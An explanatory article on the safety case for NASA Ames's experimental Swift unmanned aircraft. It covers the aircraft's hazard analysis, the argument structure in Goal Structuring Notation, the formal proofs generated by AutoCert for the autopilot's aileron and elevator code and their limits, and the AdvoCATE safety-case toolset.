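# The safety case for NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft: combining formal proof with engineering evidence

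## The Swift aircraft and the evidence its safety case had to combine

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers in the nuclear, defence and rail industries, particularly in the United Kingdom, have long written safety cases to get their systems certified. By 2011, the car industry's new functional safety standard, ISO 26262, also required one. A safety case has to show why a particular system is safe, whereas under older, prescriptive standards a developer earns approval by meeting fixed objectives and following fixed processes.

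In 2011 and 2012, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Josef Pohl at NASA's Ames Research Center in California built part of a safety case for the Swift, an experimental unmanned aircraft. Engineers usually construct such arguments by hand, with software that does little more than draw boxes and arrows. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2011) describes how the three researchers instead generated the lower part of their argument from machine-checked proofs about autopilot code and joined it to an upper part they wrote themselves.

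### Claims, strategies and proofs

The safety case presents its argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a different shape for each kind of element. Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications.

Suppose someone claims that a stepladder is safe for changing a bulb in a hallway. The strategy might be to consider each way a person could get hurt: the ladder could break, it could slip, or the light could give a shock. The manufacturer's load rating is evidence that the ladder will not break, and an inspection of its rubber feet is evidence that it will not slip. The context is a dry, level floor. If nobody has checked that the power is off, the claim that the light will not give a shock has no support yet, and GSN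 marks it as undeveloped with a diamond.

Some of the evidence for the Swift came from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code satisfies a precisely stated property. A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, not just the selected inputs that a test tries. To construct the proof, a tool first turns the code and the property into logical formulas called verification conditions. Take a routine that limits a control signal to the range from −1 to 1. It returns 1 for any input above 1, −1 for any input below −1, and any other input unchanged. Each path through the routine gives one verification condition, such as "if the input is above 1, then the returned value, 1, lies between −1 and 1". Proving all three shows that the output never leaves the range. Basir, Denney and Fischer's *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code* describes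 AutoCert, the analysis tool that Denney and his colleagues later applied to the Swift's autopilot. AutoCert generates the verification conditions and passes them to an automated theorem prover, recording facts about the code as it does so.

### The Swift and its predecessor

The Ames group behind the Swift already had an unmanned aircraft, the Exploration Aerial Vehicle (EAV), a quarter-scale Cessna 172. Corey Ippolito's *An Autonomous Autopilot Control System Design for Small-Scale UAVs* describes the autopilot the group developed for it. When Ippolito wrote the paper, that autopilot had flown only as a safety backup for an experimental one.

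The Swift began as a flying-wing glider that could carry a person. An electrically powered version flew with a pilot aboard in December 2009, for a total of 20 minutes on its first day, according to Dean Sigler's *The Autonomous Swift*. A small and mostly volunteer team at Ames then began converting it to fly without a pilot. In slides for a University of Virginia class in April 2012, Ippolito, Pai and Denney gave its wingspan as 12.8 metres, its length as 3.4 metres and its maximum take-off weight as 145 kg. Its best glide ratio was 27 to 1, so without power it could glide 2.7 kilometres in still air from a height of 100 metres.

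The system consisted of the aircraft, two ground stations and the radio links between them. A pilot on the ground could use one link to fly the aircraft directly, while another link carried telemetry and uploaded commands. The onboard autopilot could also fly a programmed mission from take-off to landing. The primary pilot could take back control at any time with a safety switch, which worked in hardware and so did not depend on the autopilot software.

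The Swift inherited its software framework, most of its autopilot and the starting list of hazards for its safety analysis from the EAV. These only partly fit the Swift, because the EAV was a stiff aircraft with conventional control surfaces, while the Swift was heavier and more flexible, carried large batteries that could explode, and had eight control surfaces spread along the wing. Denney and colleagues traced the EAV's autopilot code in detail rather than the Swift's, reasoning that the general principles are common to all autopilots.

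It is unclear whether the unmanned Swift ever flew. The 2012 slides show that the team had just installed the propulsion system, and they list the airworthiness statement and flight testing as the last development steps. Scientific American's *Mapping Underground Faults and Fractures in Surprise Valley* mentioned a plan to collect magnetic data with the Swift the following year. But the abstract of *Automating the Assembly of Aviation Safety Cases* (2014), a later journal article on the same work, described the aircraft as under development, and no published account of an unmanned flight has surfaced. NASA did report a successful test flight of the Swift HALE, but that is a different, high-altitude aircraft, built by a company named Swift. The safety case thus concerned an unfinished aircraft, and Denney and colleagues called the case preliminary.

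### Approval to fly

Denney and Pai later explained in *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS* that American public bodies such as NASA judge the airworthiness of their own unmanned aircraft, against standards acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2011 the Swift team first had to satisfy NASA's Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review Board. If satisfied, the board would state its reasonable belief that the aircraft would not break apart. The team then needed a Certificate of Authorization from the FAA, which did not require a safety or risk analysis. Finally, a second NASA panel, the Flight Readiness Review Board, had to release the aircraft for flight. In August 2011 the FAA application was on hold because the team could not yet provide the airworthiness statement.

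The developers relied mainly on range safety, which meant that if the aircraft crashed, it had to crash "inside the box". The boards were satisfied if the team could show that a crash outside the range was improbable. If the primary pilot's system failed, control would pass to a secondary system on a different channel. If that failed too, the crew would engage the autopilot. As a last resort, they would force the aircraft to spiral down until it hit the ground. The team decided the actual order of these steps before each flight. It had not done a comprehensive hazard analysis of the Swift, partly because most components were off the shelf and partly because a research project at this stage did not justify the work.

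Denney and colleagues included the vehicle and its software in the Swift's safety case, after considering whether it need only cover the range. The autopilot was only an auxiliary system, but they chose the wider scope because test flights beyond the pilot's line of sight would rely on it. Such flights were planned, since the 2012 slides include survey missions at distances of up to 100 kilometres. The autopilot was also one of the fallbacks that kept the aircraft on the range, so a fault in it could weaken range safety too.

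The Swift could get its approval without a safety case. The researchers studied safety cases on it mostly because its developers also worked at Ames and were easy to talk to. Another reason was that the FAA was deciding how to approve unmanned aircraft for the national airspace, and its interim guidance had mentioned safety cases as "an alternate method of compliance". Denney and Pai reported that the FAA later required a safety case for some operations, including flights beyond visual line of sight, although the argument inside it could remain implicit.

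### The kinds of evidence

The safety case was heterogeneous, meaning that it drew on different kinds of evidence. It had to fit within NASA's policy on aircraft operations and, below that, airworthiness requirements at Ames and a flight manual for Moffett Field, the airfield there. The review board's certificate limited the aircraft's weight to 150 kg and its speed to 170 knots. A fully loaded Swift came within 5 kg of the weight limit.

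Procedures, unlike standards, describe what the crew does on the day. They assign roles to the flight manager, the pilots, the ground station operator and the safety officers, and include checklists for each stage. Before every flight, the crew had to rotate the aircraft to calibrate its heading, because magnetised material on board disturbs the magnetometer. On landing, the autopilot would usually line the aircraft up with the runway. It was not clear what the autopilot would do in a sudden gust, so the pilot would take over for the last moments, a precaution that no proof about the code could replace.

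The theory of aerodynamic stability supplied some of the numbers in the autopilot's control laws. Close to steady flight, an aircraft approximately follows the linear equation

x′(t) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

where x is the state of the aircraft, u is the control input, and the matrices A and B describe how each affects the motion. If the controls stay still, the solution is a sum of terms that each contain a factor e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of A. The eigenvalues come in pairs, n ± iω, and each pair corresponds to one natural way for the aircraft to oscillate. The value of ω sets the frequency. If n is negative the oscillation dies away, and if n is positive it grows and the aircraft is unstable.

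This only works if angles stay small, sideways motion does not affect up-and-down motion, and equations derived for one flight condition hold for a range of them. Denney and colleagues accepted these simplifying assumptions as standard for fixed-wing aircraft, and added that the pilots had never noticed any non-linear behaviour in flights at Crow's Landing, the group's auxiliary test site. Those flights must have been of earlier aircraft such as the EAV, so they are weaker evidence for the more flexible Swift.

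The stability results helped the team choose actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces. An actuator had to respond at least four times as fast as the aircraft's fastest oscillation, and preferably ten times. It also had to overcome the hinge moment, the turning force of the air on the control surface. The team took important figures, including hinge moments, from manufacturers' datasheets and did not cross-check them directly. Static load tests on the ground checked them indirectly by showing whether the hinges and actuators could handle the loads. The engineers could also compare their computer model of the airflow with a hinge-moment equation from a 1933 wind-tunnel paper.

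The team calibrated the Pitot tube, which measures airspeed, because it had assembled that sensor itself, and it used the same calibration data for the EAV and the Swift. For most other components it relied on the manufacturers' calibration. The calibration figures went directly into the code, and a proof that the code uses them correctly does not show that they are accurate.

The key number for range safety was the expected casualty rate, which the range safety officer calculates from the probability of an impact, a factor for how well people on the ground are protected, the area in which a crash would be lethal, and the population density. In practice, the officer usually fixes the rate at one in a million per flight hour and solves for the highest population density over which the aircraft may fly. The lethal area grows with the wingspan, so the Swift's wide wings lower that limit.

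The team also tested the system in four configurations, each with less simulation than the one before:

| Configuration | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | Control software | Everything else, on a desktop computer |
| Hardware in the loop | Ground stations and wireless link | The aircraft, including its actuators |
| Iron bird | Flight computer and actuators | Sensors |
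| Flight testing | The complete system, including sensors | None |

In each configuration, the team ran set scenarios, such as high winds or an engine failure at 400 feet. The term "flight testing" also covered ground tests, because they used the same set-up as tests in the air.

Experts had to judge whether these were the right scenarios and whether there were enough of them. They also had to judge whether one subsystem resembled another closely enough to share its safety properties, and much of the reuse from the EAV depended on such judgments. Denney and colleagues noted that engineers rarely write these judgments down and that even their teammates may not know of them. They wanted the safety case to state each one with its reasons and assumptions.

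The proofs about the autopilot depended on other evidence too. Someone had to justify that the formulas matched the real requirements and that AutoCert was sound. The proofs also assumed a set of axioms and the behaviour of library functions, and these assumptions needed testing or inspection.

Denney and colleagues used the term "non-formal" for everything that did not come from formal methods, from eigenvalue calculations to pilots' remarks. They avoided "informal" because it suggests lower standards, and much of this material involved rigorous engineering and mathematics. However, "informal" still appears in their introduction, partly in wording from the NASA research call they were answering.

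### From spacecraft code to a whole aircraft

The Swift work built on the paper that Basir and colleagues presented in March 2011. They had generated safety cases for spacecraft navigation code, which a commercial tool had generated from a design model. AutoCert's analysis provided the core of the argument, and an engineer could add context, justifications and test evidence through a separate file, so the method already combined proofs with other evidence. In one of the spacecraft examples, though, the hazard analysis appears only as a label on a software requirement. For the Swift, Denney and colleagues added an argument above the software. They began a hazard analysis of the aircraft itself, argued by hand from its results down to the autopilot, and attached the generated argument there. NASA published the contractor report on the Swift in August 2011, and it remains the fullest public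 account. Denney, Pai and Pohl presented the method in *Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* at a conference in Paris in July 2012, and the journal article followed in 2014.

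## The argument from aircraft hazards down to the autopilot code

The Swift's safety case starts with a claim about the whole aircraft and ends with claims about single variables in its autopilot. Denney and colleagues traced one line of this argument in full, for software failures during descent. That line begins with a hazard analysis, which lists conditions that could cause injury or damage and rates the risk of each.

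### Hazards and their ratings

The list inherited from the EAV contained ten hazards, such as a stuck servo, a failed connector or a lost radio link. Denney and colleagues added more by brainstorming and reading the Swift's design documents, and Ippolito confirmed the additions were valid.

How dangerous a failure is can depend on when it happens. A failed nose-wheel actuator poses no risk in cruise, but it does in the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown. The analysis therefore had to consider each phase of flight, and the published part covers the approach, during the descent. Each hazard gets a letter for its likelihood and a number for its severity:

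| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Hazardous | 3 Major | 4 Minor | 5 No safety effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Probable | **1A** | **2A** | **3A** | 4A | 5A |
| B Remote | **1B** | **2B** | 3B | 4B | 5B |
| C Extremely remote | **1C** | 2C | 3C | 4C | 5C |
| D Extremely improbable | 1D | 2D | 3D | 4D | 5D |

The categories in bold are those that Denney and colleagues suggested might be unacceptable without specific measures to reduce the risk.

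One of the hazards is a failure of the autopilot's controller, the module that calculates the signals for the control surfaces. Denney and colleagues rated this hazard 3A (probable and major). Possible causes ranged from memory corruption to a misreading of control theory, and the failure could lead to the loss of the aircraft. If the controller failed, the pilot on the ground could override it, or a separate failsafe autopilot could take over. The analysis produced a requirement that the failsafe autopilot take control within a specified time after the system detects the failure. It also listed a corrective action, verifying that the controller's code was correct, and the formal proofs contribute to that verification.

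Denney and colleagues assigned the likelihoods and severities themselves and wrote that these do not reflect the actual risk of the hazards in the Swift. They planned to replace them with values from domain experts and data. One provisional entry rates nose-wheel steering failure during approach as 2B, "hazardous", but lists no known consequence in that phase. The 3A rating therefore illustrates how the method derives a requirement from a hazard, but it is not evidence that the controller was likely to fail.

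### From safe manoeuvres to control signals

The analysis led to three high-level requirements for the autopilot:

- **A1:** it shall interpret all commands correctly.
- **A2:** it shall execute safe manoeuvres for all commands.
- **A3:** it shall maintain accurate information about the state of the aircraft.

A1 and A2 came partly from two other hazards during approach, both rated 2B: faulty waypoint data and failure of the whole autopilot module. A3 matters because a pilot on the ground cannot fly the aircraft safely on wrong information.

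Denney and colleagues chose A2 as their target. The autopilot was meant to satisfy it by limiting the output of each of its blocks, including speed, pitch and roll. The designers did not directly limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Wind makes that angle uncertain, so they set conservative limits on pitch and roll instead. They also made the throttle, rather than the elevators, the default control for altitude, because an autopilot that tried to hold altitude by raising the nose after an engine failure would eventually stall the aircraft.

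Denney and colleagues used A2 to derive the requirement that the autopilot correctly compute its outputs to the actuators. They then split this into two low-level requirements, one for the aileron control variable and one for the elevator's. Ailerons roll the aircraft, and elevators pitch its nose up or down.

This refinement followed the structure of the code and produced a long list of requirements, only one of which was that the outputs be correct. Others were that the sensor data arrive properly and that the flight management system, which tracks the current command, switch correctly between the phases of a landing. The refinement also dropped any explicit mention of limits, so whether the low-level requirements still support A2 depends on what "correctly" means.

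### From "safe" to "correct"

The hand-built argument has these main layers:

1. The Swift is safe at a given site, in certain weather, for a specified mission and in a specific configuration.
2. The system mitigates failures of the avionics software during descent.
3. The autopilot module is correct.
4. The implementation of the controller module is correct.
5. The implementation of the controller for each control surface is correct, including those for the aileron and the elevator.

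Dividing the top claim first by phase of flight deals early with hazards whose risk changes during the flight, such as the nose-wheel failure, while dividing it first by subsystem makes the argument easier to maintain and to split into modules. Denney and colleagues expected the choice to change the structure of the safety case but left that for later study. The argument also includes the flight-day procedures as evidence that the crew guards against actuator failures caused by poor maintenance.

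Between the second and third layers, the argument moves from safety to correctness. These differ because software can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification is wrong, or violate its specification harmlessly, for example by misspelling a word in a log file. Denney and colleagues acknowledged that a safety claim does not always need an argument about correctness. They justified the step by stating, as context in the argument, that incorrect behaviour of this software is unsafe. The failsafe autopilot is a clear case because the aircraft depends on it when something else has already failed. In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai gave a similar reason for the aileron requirement: the safety analysis had shown that it was a requirement for safety as well as correctness.

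If incorrect behaviour is unsafe, the software must be correct to be safe, but correct software is not necessarily safe. Other branches of the argument have to fill that gap. One claims that the autopilot satisfies A1 to A3, and another claims that the software reliably receives the input it expects. Lower down, the claim that the autopilot is correct needs support from both its design and its implementation. Denney and colleagues judged that these might not be enough, so they added a placeholder for an argument that the autopilot meets the higher-level requirements on the aircraft.

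They left that placeholder undeveloped and worked mainly on how the controller was implemented. The part of the argument that reaches the proofs therefore concerns whether the code matches its specification. It leaves open whether an aircraft that follows the specification would fly safely.

### How the autopilot calculates the aileron signal

Suppose the aircraft is flying from one waypoint to the next and has drifted off the line between them. The autopilot gets it back in three steps:

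1. It measures the distance to the line, called the cross-track error, and converts this into a heading correction. Adding the correction to the heading of the line gives the desired heading.
2. It subtracts the desired heading from the current heading and converts the resulting heading error into a desired roll angle.
3. It subtracts the desired roll from the current roll and converts the resulting roll error into a signal for the aileron, between −1 and 1.

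Each conversion uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard feedback formula:

output = P·e + I·s + D·(e′ − e)

Here e is the current error, e′ is the error at the previous step, and s is a running sum of the errors, which the code keeps within set bounds. P, I and D are constants called gains, which engineers tune to get the response they want. Textbooks usually put e − e′ in the last term, but departing from that convention had no effect here because the D gains were all zero.

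The I gains for these three controllers were also zero, so each controller multiplied its error by P. Suppose an aircraft is flying due north with its wings level, 100 feet east of a line that also runs north. The autopilot's configuration scripts set the cross-track gain to 0.004 radians per foot, which gives a correction of 0.4 radians, or about 23°. The code first makes the correction positive, then reverses its sign if the aircraft is to the right of the line, as it is here. The desired heading is therefore −0.4 radians, or about 23° west of north.

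The heading error is 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4. The heading gain is −1, so the desired roll is −0.4, a 23° bank to the left. The roll error is again 0.4, and multiplying it by the roll gain of 0.5 gives an aileron signal of 0.2. If the aircraft had been much further from the line, the code would have capped the heading correction at 45° and the bank at 40°.

One PID controller converts the altitude error into a desired pitch, and a second converts the pitch error into the elevator signal.

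### Working backwards from the output

To verify the aileron calculation, Denney and colleagues first had to state the requirement formally. They labeled each quantity, using labels such as "current roll", "roll error" or "desired aileron". The property to prove was that the output variable holds a "desired aileron" quantity. These labels work much like physical units. Denney and Fischer explained in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* that reviewers of mathematical code have to check requirements like units and coordinate frames even though the code does not state them.

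AutoCert recognises computations using patterns called schemas. In one schema, a current roll minus a desired roll is a roll error. In another, the roll controller turns a roll error into a desired aileron value.

AutoCert starts from the output variable and finds where the code assigns it, at line 542 of the controller's source file. The matching schema needs a roll error, so AutoCert looks for the place where the code computes one. That computation needs a desired roll, which needs a heading error, which needs a desired heading, and so on back to the cross-track error. The search ends at inputs such as the aircraft's position, heading and roll, whose labels AutoCert assumes are correct.

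Most of the verification conditions that AutoCert generates for the aileron concern adjustments that the code makes to a value between one recognised computation and the next. Suppose the current heading is 170° and the desired heading is −170°. Subtraction gives an error of 340°, although the aircraft only needs to turn by 20°. The code corrects this by subtracting 360°, which gives −20°. The verification condition is that the result is still a heading error. A theorem prover can derive this from an axiom that subtracting a full turn from a heading error above 180° leaves a heading error.

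AutoCert generated 51 verification conditions for the aileron and 13 for the elevator, and a suite of five automated theorem provers proved all of them. A diagram that Denney and colleagues published with these results marks some conditions as unproved, presumably because it shows an earlier stage of the work.

### What the proofs establish

The proofs show that the code computes each output through recognised computations, applied to the right kinds of quantity. A proof would fail, for example, if a programmer fed a heading error into the roll controller, or subtracted the current roll from the desired roll instead of the reverse, because the published schemas and axioms would not supply the label that the next step needs.

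The proofs do not show that the gains are right, because the schemas do not include them. The same proof applies whether the cross-track gain is −1, the default in the code, or 0.004, the value in the scripts. With the scripts' value, the autopilot orders the full 45° correction when the aircraft is about 196 feet from the line, but with the default it would do so at less than one foot. The proofs also do not show that the aircraft is stable, because stability depends on how the aircraft responds to the signals, and the proofs contain no model of its motion.

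Even the PID formula lies outside the proofs, because the PID controller is one of the library functions whose behaviour AutoCert assumes.

The proofs also don't cover the limits that were supposed to make manoeuvres safe. A desired roll has the same label before and after the code caps it at 40°, so the proof should still succeed if a programmer deleted the cap, even though the aircraft could then bank too steeply. Denney and colleagues listed checks on physical bounds as future work, so for now the proofs support A2 only in part.

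Some sign errors could also pass verification. One axiom states that if a value is a desired heading correction, then so is its negative. The proof needs such an axiom because the code reverses the correction depending on which side of the line the aircraft is on, but the axiom does not mention the side. If a programmer reversed the check for which side the aircraft is on, the aircraft in the example would turn 23° east, away from the line, and the autopilot would order a larger turn as the distance grew. The verification conditions would apparently still be provable. This is an inference from the published axioms, as Denney and colleagues did not report testing it.

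The axioms for the heading of the line have a similar weakness. They allow both the heading from the previous waypoint to the next one and its opposite. Comments beside the axioms mention an angle that determines which of the two is correct, but the formulas omit it. Ruling out these errors would require a stronger property, for example, that the desired heading leads back towards the line.

The axioms, schemas and function specifications form the domain theory, which Denney and colleagues called preliminary and not yet validated. Denney and Pai described increasing levels of scrutiny for axioms. Engineers can assume them, inspect them, or test them against an executable model, which can also be inspected. A test of the sign axiom could have exposed the problem if the model defined a desired correction as one that brings the aircraft back to the line.

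The proofs also cover only some of the conditions in which the autopilot operates. Denney and colleagues listed 20 assumptions behind the aileron proof, including that the controller is in its ordinary cross-track mode. During the flare, the controller switches to a variant of that mode in which the aircraft does not turn back for a waypoint it has passed. The aileron proof therefore does not appear to cover the flare.

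It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the Swift. Denney and colleagues called the verified file Swift autopilot code, but they had traced the EAV's code. The EAV has separate ailerons and elevators, while the Swift has elevons, which do both jobs, so a further step that the proofs don't cover must combine the aileron and elevator signals.

Finally, the controller depends on other software, including Windows XP Embedded, the operating system on the flight computer. Joe Wlad, an engineer authorised to act for the FAA, wrote an appendix on certification for the work of Denney and colleagues. He recommended following DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time. At its strictest level, all the software on the aircraft would have to be verified, unless partitions stopped faults from spreading between components. He gave the example of a design error in the operating system that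 causes two critical autopilot tasks to interfere with each other. The autopilot could then lose control of the aircraft even if its aileron calculation was correct.

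## How proofs were turned into argument, and what AdvoCATE became

The simplest way to use a proof in a safety case is to draw a circle for it under the claim it supports. Denney and Pai called this black-box evidence. A reviewer who sees only the circle knows that a tool reported success, but cannot judge whether to trust the tool or whether the property it proved is enough to support the claim. For example, the reviewer might assume that a circle labelled "aileron code verified" covers the bank-angle limit, which the aileron proof leaves out.

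Aviation standards address trust in tools mainly through tool qualification, in which a developer shows that a tool meets a set of process objectives. Denney and his colleagues instead made AutoCert's reasoning part of the argument, so that a reviewer could follow it from the claim down to the line of code.

### From AutoCert's output to an argument

AutoCert writes its results to a file in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. The file has an entry for each variable that AutoCert analysed. Denney and colleagues gave the main items in each entry a place in the argument:

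| Item in AutoCert's file | Place in the argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variable and its required property | Claim | The aileron output is a "desired aileron" value |
| Location in the code | Context for the strategy | Line 542 |
| Schema that AutoCert matched | Context for the strategy | The aileron calculation |
| Verification conditions | Smaller claims, each needing a proof | Two conditions |
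| Variables it depends on | Smaller claims, broken down in the same way | The roll error variable is a "roll error" |

The file is a flat list. The entry for the aileron lists the roll error as a dependency, but the details of the roll error are in a separate entry. A conversion script therefore turns the list into a tree by nesting each entry inside the one that depends on it. A Java program then makes a GSN box for each item in the tree and goes through the tree again to draw the arrows.

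An engineer marks where the tree belongs by writing a tag such as "autocert:1" in the comment field of a hand-written claim. The number identifies a requirement in AutoCert's input file. The Java program finds the tag, replaces that claim with the top of the generated tree, and leaves the rest of the hand-written argument unchanged. In 2011 it saved the result in the format of ASCE, a commercial safety case editor.

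At line 542, the code passes the roll error to the roll controller and stores the result as the aileron signal. The generated strategy breaks down the correctness property at that line. Its two verification conditions check that the value arriving from line 539 is a roll error, which is what the controller needs. The remaining claim is that the roll error variable holds a roll error. This leads to line 538, where the code subtracts the desired roll from the current roll, and the argument repeats the same structure. Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2018) includes a later diagram of this step, in which the theorem prover SPASS had proved both conditions.

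Each branch continues until it reaches a proof, an assumption or a library function. For a proof, the evidence circle gives the path to the proof file, and a context box names the prover. For a library function, a separate file records whether someone tested or inspected it, and the test or inspection serves as evidence in the argument.

This shows the structure of the reasoning but not all of its content. The published boxes name each verification condition but omit its formula and the axioms used to prove it. A reviewer can see that the aileron signal depends on the roll error, but would have to open other files to find the axiom that lets the code reverse a heading correction on either side of the line.

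The grafting also hid a step in the argument. The hand-written claim was that the controller's implementation is correct for the aileron, and the generated claim was that a variable has a certain label. The program merged the two into one box, so the argument included no reason for treating the label as an adequate interpretation of "correct".

### The reverse route and the checks

An engineer may write the upper argument before anyone has verified the code, so Denney and colleagues also built a generator that produces AutoCert's input from the argument. It searches the hand-written argument for "autocert" tags and uses the type of each tagged box to decide whether it holds a requirement or an assumption. It then writes the requirements and assumptions to a new input file or adds them to an existing one.

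For this to work, the boxes must contain text that AutoCert can read, such as the name of the aileron variable and its label. Denney and colleagues wrote that the Swift's aileron and elevator claims "could have had" such text. The published claims are in English, so the Swift team apparently did not use this method for those claims.

They checked the conversion in three ways:

- **Test scripts** ran AutoCert on a set of examples and confirmed that it produced the expected files, verification conditions and proofs.
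- **Format checks** came with the software, since each program in the chain rejects a badly formed file. ASCE also rejects duplicate boxes.
- **Inspection** covered the finished Swift argument. Denney and colleagues confirmed that each code location and each dependency between computations was correct.

Inspection mattered most, because a file could pass every format check and still contain a wrong argument, for example if the conversion script attached the roll error to the elevator instead of the aileron. Denney and colleagues did not prove that the conversion preserves AutoCert's reasoning, so anyone applying it to another system would need to inspect the result again.

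### AdvoCATE in 2012

The Assurance Case Automation Toolset (AdvoCATE) grew out of the same project. Denney, Pai and Pohl presented it in *AdvoCATE* (2012) as a graphical editor for GSN with several automated functions, built on the Eclipse programming platform. It could display the generated arguments without ASCE.

Engineers could attach metadata to each box, such as whether a claim was a high-level or low-level requirement, a link to an entry in the hazard table, or a risk rating like "remote, hazardous". The "autocert" tag also became metadata. AdvoCATE coloured the boxes by their metadata, for example red for a high risk.

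AdvoCATE could also exchange arguments with the editors ASCE, CertWare and D-Case. It translated each format to and from a common standard, the Argumentation Metamodel, so adding another editor would take one new two-way translator rather than one for every existing format. When a format held information that AdvoCATE had no place for, the translator kept it in a comment to restore later, but it discarded the diagram's layout.

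AdvoCATE also counted the boxes of each type and calculated what share of the claims had support. It could write out the argument as text or as a table, and list the work that remained.

Denney and colleagues used most of these functions on the Swift argument. AdvoCATE joined the argument's hand-written and generated parts, arranged the boxes, calculated the metrics, and produced a table and a to-do list. They gave no example of moving the argument to CertWare or D-Case.

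The to-do list included large gaps, such as the claim that the team had mitigated failure hazards during cruise. It also included one of the assumptions behind the aileron proof, that a variable for the starting waypoint holds a position in north-east coordinates. If the safety case had treated the proof as black-box evidence, this assumption would have stayed inside the tool's files. Because it was on the list, an engineer could see that it still needed support.

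### Building argument from tables

The upper part of the Swift argument still had to be written by hand, but much of the argument was implicit in the tables of hazards and requirements that the Swift's engineers already kept. Denney and Pai, in *A Lightweight Methodology for Safety Case Assembly* (2012), gave rules for converting such tables into GSN.

A hazard becomes a claim that the hazard is mitigated, and a cause becomes a claim that the cause is managed. A mitigation or a verification method becomes a strategy. A requirement becomes a claim that the requirement holds, and the document recording its verification becomes evidence.

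Denney and Pai tried the rules on the Swift's propulsion hazards. One was that someone might program the motor controller incorrectly. The rules produced this chain:

1. **Claim:** propulsion system hazards are mitigated.
2. **Claim:** incorrect programming of the motor controller is mitigated.
3. **Claim:** improper procedures for checking the programming before flight are managed.
4. **Strategy:** argue by checklist.
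5. **Claim:** the requirement to check the engine software during pre-deployment checkout holds.
6. **Strategy:** argue by checklist.
7. **Claim:** left blank, for an engineer to fill in.
8. **Evidence:** the pre-deployment checklist.

The checklist is both the safeguard and the evidence for it. An engineer would have to state in the blank claim what the checklist shows, because the tables do not contain that information.

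The rules also add standard assumptions, for example that the engineers have identified all hazards "to the extent possible". These assumptions are the hardest parts of the argument to justify, and the conversion doesn't support them. Denney and Pai marked most generated claims and strategies as undeveloped because the tables might be incomplete.

Denney and Pai also defined when an argument matches the tables. There must be a function ι that maps each hazard, cause and requirement to its own claim, and each mitigation and verification method to a strategy. The function must preserve order, so if requirement y comes under requirement x in the tables, the claim ι(y) must come somewhere below ι(x) in the argument. They stated without proof that their rules always produce a matching argument.

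Because the two structures correspond, changes can also go from the argument back to the tables. In the motor controller example, Denney and Pai added two strategies to the argument, one for checking the programmed values statically and one for checking them while the software runs. These added two mitigations to the hazards table and two requirements to the requirements table. Engineers could therefore keep using their tables without maintaining the argument separately. When the paper appeared, Denney and Pai were still implementing the rules in AdvoCATE.

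### The 2013 redesign

The 2011 conversion worked only for AutoCert. In 2013, Denney and Pai rebuilt it around argument patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks for the details of a particular system or tool. They observed that formal verification generally follows the same course, in which someone states a requirement formally, a tool repeatedly breaks it down, and each remaining piece is proved or inspected.

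The claim formalisation pattern, which covers the start of this process, places the formal statement below the English claim in a separate box. The 2018 version also adds a claim that the formal requirement is a valid reading of the English one, and another that the chosen variable is the right one. These changes were an important repair because the 2011 method had merged the English and formal claims. The added claims show reviewers where to ask whether "desired aileron" captures what "correct" should mean, but the published part of the Swift argument gives no evidence for either.

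Another pattern breaks down the formal claim. It starts with the claim that a property holds at a particular place in the code, and it offers two ways to support it:

- **Decomposition** produces verification conditions, further claims about properties, or both. Each verification condition leads to a claim that a proof exists, and then to the proof itself.
- **Inspection** is for cases where AutoCert cannot break down the claim or produce a verification condition, so a person has to examine it.

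A further claim about a property has the same form as the claim at the top of the pattern, so the pattern loops back to it. A finished argument cannot contain a loop, because a claim would then support itself. AdvoCATE therefore unrolls the loop, making a new copy of the structure for each step in AutoCert's analysis.

The details come from a data table. Its columns correspond to the blanks in the pattern. Each row fills one path through the pattern and gives the point where the new piece attaches to the existing argument. For the aileron, one row could supply line 542 and its verification conditions, and a later row could attach the claim about the roll error beneath it. AdvoCATE goes through the rows in order, fills in a copy of the relevant part of the pattern, and connects it to the argument.

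Another pattern, for larger pieces of software, divides a requirement among the components before breaking down individual properties. The aileron claim did not need it.

Engineers could now run the whole process from AdvoCATE. They selected an English claim, chose "Formalize" from a menu and filled in the formal details. They then chose "Verify By", and AdvoCATE ran AutoCert, put its output in the data table, filled in the pattern and added the result below the claim. Engineers no longer had to write AutoCert's notation into the argument beforehand, as they did with the earlier reverse route.

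### Certification objectives and remaining limits

Denney and Pai also compared the generated argument with DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, which succeeded DO-178B. DO-333 has objectives for showing that verification covers the high-level and low-level requirements. The argument provides relevant evidence by linking each formalised requirement to the proofs that support it. Another objective is to trace source code to low-level requirements, which the argument does by linking line numbers to the claims above them.

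Denney and Pai described these as examples and wrote that many other objectives had similar links. A link shows where to find evidence for an objective, but a certifier would still have to decide whether that evidence is good enough. They did not report having a certifier review the mapping.

Their method exposes the reasoning AutoCert follows, but it contains no argument that AutoCert or the theorem provers work correctly. Denney and Pai acknowledged that tool qualification remained to be addressed.

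Another limit was that AutoCert's connection to AdvoCATE was hard-coded. To add a new tool without programming, a user would need to be able to specify its patterns, how its output fills them, its input and output formats, and the command that runs it. Denney and Pai had a preliminary connection for IKOS, which analyses code by a different method, abstract interpretation. But in 2018 they reported that connections to individual tools were still hard-coded.

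### AdvoCATE after the Swift

By 2018, AdvoCATE could collapse a group of boxes into one, because large generated arguments are difficult to read. Collapsing the whole argument generated from a proof gives a single evidence box, as in the black-box approach, except that a reviewer can open it to see the argument.

AdvoCATE could also search an argument and check its structure. Denney and Pai searched part of the Swift argument for claims about federal regulations and found some that lacked full support. They also checked whether every claim in that part eventually led to evidence. Some did not, and AdvoCATE listed them. A successful check would only have shown that the evidence was present, since AdvoCATE cannot check whether a document supports the claim above it.

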